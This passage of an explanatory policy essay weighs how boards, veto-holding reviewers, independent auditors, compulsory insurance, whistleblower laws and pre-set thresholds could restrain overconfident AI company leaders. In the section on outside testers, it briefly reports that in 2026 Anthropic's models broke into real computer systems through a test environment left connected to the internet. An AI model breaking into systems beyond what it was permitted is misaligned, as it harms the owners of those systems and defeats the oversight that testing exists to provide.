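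The study found that research spending under confident leaders was associated with lower company value before the act, but not afterwards. This gives little support to critics who worry that oversight suppresses useful boldness. However, a study of company value could miss an invention that a cautious board turned down and nobody else made.

If the act caused these changes, companies that already met its main requirements should have changed little. In almost all tests, they showed no significant change. However, the researchers could check compliance for only about 7,500 of their observations, and real effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample. One kind of risk also fell at the companies that already complied, which suggests that something besides the act helped reduce it.

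Another problem is that the act came just after the dot-com crash. Leaders with very profitable options tended to run companies whose shares had boomed, and those companies might have cut back anyway. Banerjee and colleagues got similar results when they measured confidence from press articles, but they had articles for only three of the seven years they studied and filled in the rest. This is decent evidence that oversight can restrain an overconfident leader without costing shareholders money. It doesn't show which part of the act mattered, or whether it made anyone safer.

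### What AI companies' boards can do

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025. OpenAI's framework lets a board committee demand reports from the company's leaders and lets the board reverse their decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives its board or risk committee the final say. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for board-level oversight of risk.

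Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of release decisions afterwards. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors, so the trust could replace a board that kept backing a reckless chief executive. But replacing a board would take far longer than stopping a launch.

A board also can't reverse every decision. It can withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded or undo an attack that has already happened.

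OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but investors and staff, many of whom threatened to move to Microsoft, forced them to take him back. Blocking a single launch would probably have met less resistance, because few employees would threaten to leave over a delay of a few weeks. A board that can stop a release may therefore have more practical power than one that can only fire the chief executive.

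Directors may share the chief executive's bias, and the usual tests of independence wouldn't reveal it, because they check for financial and family ties to the company. A company could reserve a board seat for someone who has publicly disagreed with its chief executive about risk, but whoever appoints the directors may not want such a person.

### A reviewer who can stop a launch

Few companies give anyone outside top management a veto over releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Anthropic comes closer to requiring two people to approve a release, because its Responsible Scaling Officer decides alongside the chief executive.

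Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are unsafe, and that a chief executive deciding alone would release 40 percent of the unsafe models and 95 percent of the safe ones. A reviewer with a veto would approve 20 percent of the unsafe models and 90 percent of the safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, the veto cuts unsafe releases from 4 to 0.8 but increases the number of safe models delayed from 4.5 to about 13. The veto is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless delay.

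If the reviewer always agrees with the chief executive, however, the veto achieves nothing. The board should therefore choose the reviewer, and only the board should be able to dismiss them.

In Espitia's example of a nuclear plant, the director does best with a risk manager who trusts the warning signals too little. This suggests that a board that is more cautious than its staff should want a reviewer who isn't easily reassured by a test that finds no problems.

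Espitia also examines how to pay the manager. In the numerical version of the earlier example, the underconfident manager provides 1.5 units too little precaution whatever the signal. The director's best remedy is a bonus that is the same after either signal, which reduces the shortfall to 0.75 units. A calibrated manager would need a bonus 16 times as large after a "safe" signal as after a "dangerous" one. A launch decision is simpler than choosing a level of precaution, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it fits the common-sense view that a reviewer shouldn't earn more when a model ships.

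A veto also fails if nobody sends the model for review. Mira Murati's testimony suggests that this happened, or nearly happened, at OpenAI. A company could prevent it by setting up its systems so that no model can go live without the reviewer's electronic approval.

### Outside testers

Outside testers don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, so they have less reason to report what the chief executive wants to hear. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices (*New Survey*). Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models, though their agreement doesn't show that audits prevent accidents.

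Companies have been slower to give up control over what auditors publish. None of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Federal review is also voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

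Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire independent organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill would also have moved the regulation of frontier safety from states such as California to the federal government, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

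An auditor hired by a company may go easy on it to keep its business. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

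AI auditors could work under similar rules, although a pollution reading is easier to check than a judgment that a model is safe. A license alone would not remove the incentive to please the client.

Outside testing also creates risks. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems after a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Letting more people access an unreleased model also gives thieves more ways to steal it.

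### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a leader pay for safety without changing the leader's mind. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage that it would have to pay for. An insurer that adds 30 percent for its costs and profit would charge $130 million a year. But a founder who thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size would value the insurance at about $25 million a year and refuse to buy it.

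Suppose the law requires the insurance, and safety work costing $40 million a year would halve the risk. If the insurer can verify the work, it can reduce the premium by $65 million, so the founder does it. Without the insurance, the founder would have considered the work a waste of money, because by the founder's estimate of the risk it would have prevented only $12.5 million of expected damage.

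*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a legal requirement to buy insurance is probably necessary because overconfident founders buy too little. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could gain from such a law, but the company did not fund the research.

The main danger of insurance is that it gives a company less reason to be careful, since someone else pays for the accident. Insurance therefore makes the public safer only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Insurers sometimes instead help their clients hide information or comply only on paper.

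American nuclear plant operators already had liability insurance in 1979, but it did not prevent a reactor at Three Mile Island from partly melting down. Afterwards the industry set up an institute to inspect plants, and an insurer that the operators own together. Operators must belong to the institute to get this insurance, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout concludes that an insurer owned by its policyholders is better at policing an industry, and recommends one for AI that covers only catastrophic risks.

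AI insurers would have far less accident data than nuclear insurers do. If they underestimated the danger as much as the founder did, their premiums would not correct the founder's mistake. Trout also estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so they would have little reason to care whether a disaster cost $50 billion or $5 trillion, and no insurer could pay claims after human extinction.

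### Protection for staff who report risks

An employee may see a danger that insurers, directors and outside testers miss. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe exists, a developer may not punish them for reporting it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

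The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This helps warnings reach the board, although a model could be in use for almost three months before the directors read about its flaw.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect contractors and former employees. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Under the bill, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone a company punished for reporting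 could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the program for people who report securities fraud. Suppose an employee owns $3 million of company shares, and a warning that delays a launch would reduce the share price by 10 percent. Speaking up would cost the employee $300,000 even if the company never retaliated. A reward could offset that loss, but it might also attract exaggerated claims.

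### Deciding in advance

Companies can also make it harder for leaders to talk themselves into a release, for example by deciding which test will count and what result is unacceptable before anyone runs it. Suppose each of three independent tests would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. A leader who must rely on a test chosen beforehand will approve the model 20 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a leader who can see all three results and rely on the most favorable.

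Vague risk thresholds also leave leaders a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published safety framework. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. Such fines may also encourage companies to write vaguer rules.

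Fixed thresholds can be wrong too. If testers find a danger that no threshold covers, the company should still be able to stop. It would be safer to let staff tighten a threshold quickly but require the board's approval, with published reasons, to loosen one.

Another useful habit is to record forecasts and score them later. Suppose a chief executive says that each release has a 2 percent chance of a serious security incident, while the testers say 10 percent. If 4 of the next 40 releases have such an incident, the board should trust the testers more, because a result that bad would happen less than 1 percent of the time if the chief executive were right. Scoring forecasts can expose overconfidence about problems that come up often, but it can't show who is right about extinction.

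There is some experimental evidence that people can learn to forecast better. In a US government tournament that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in estimating probabilities. Each year, their forecasts scored roughly 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The questions were mostly about world politics and resolved within months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes much faster than someone predicting an AI catastrophe could.

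A third habit is the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. This lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it on 178 people judging a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. But the experiment didn't show that their judgments became more accurate, and a premortem could make an already cautious team too pessimistic.

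### When rivals are in a hurry

None of these arrangements removes the pressure of competition. A reviewer with a veto may, like the chief executive, approve a risky model because a less careful rival is about to release something similar. Several of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed measure risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its own rules. Better forecasts might not help either, since companies in the race models described earlier take severe risks even when they know the odds.

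Rules that bind every company help more with this problem than voluntary ones. If all developers had to wait for an outside audit, and the audits took about as long for each, none would fall behind. A jointly owned insurer could go further. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents and could vote for the insurer's board, so it would have a reason and a way to restrain a reckless rival. Trout adds that a government mandate could protect such cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which was one of the companies' worries about agreeing to slow down in 2026. However, an American mandate would not bind developers in China, so American leaders could still point to them as a reason to hurry.
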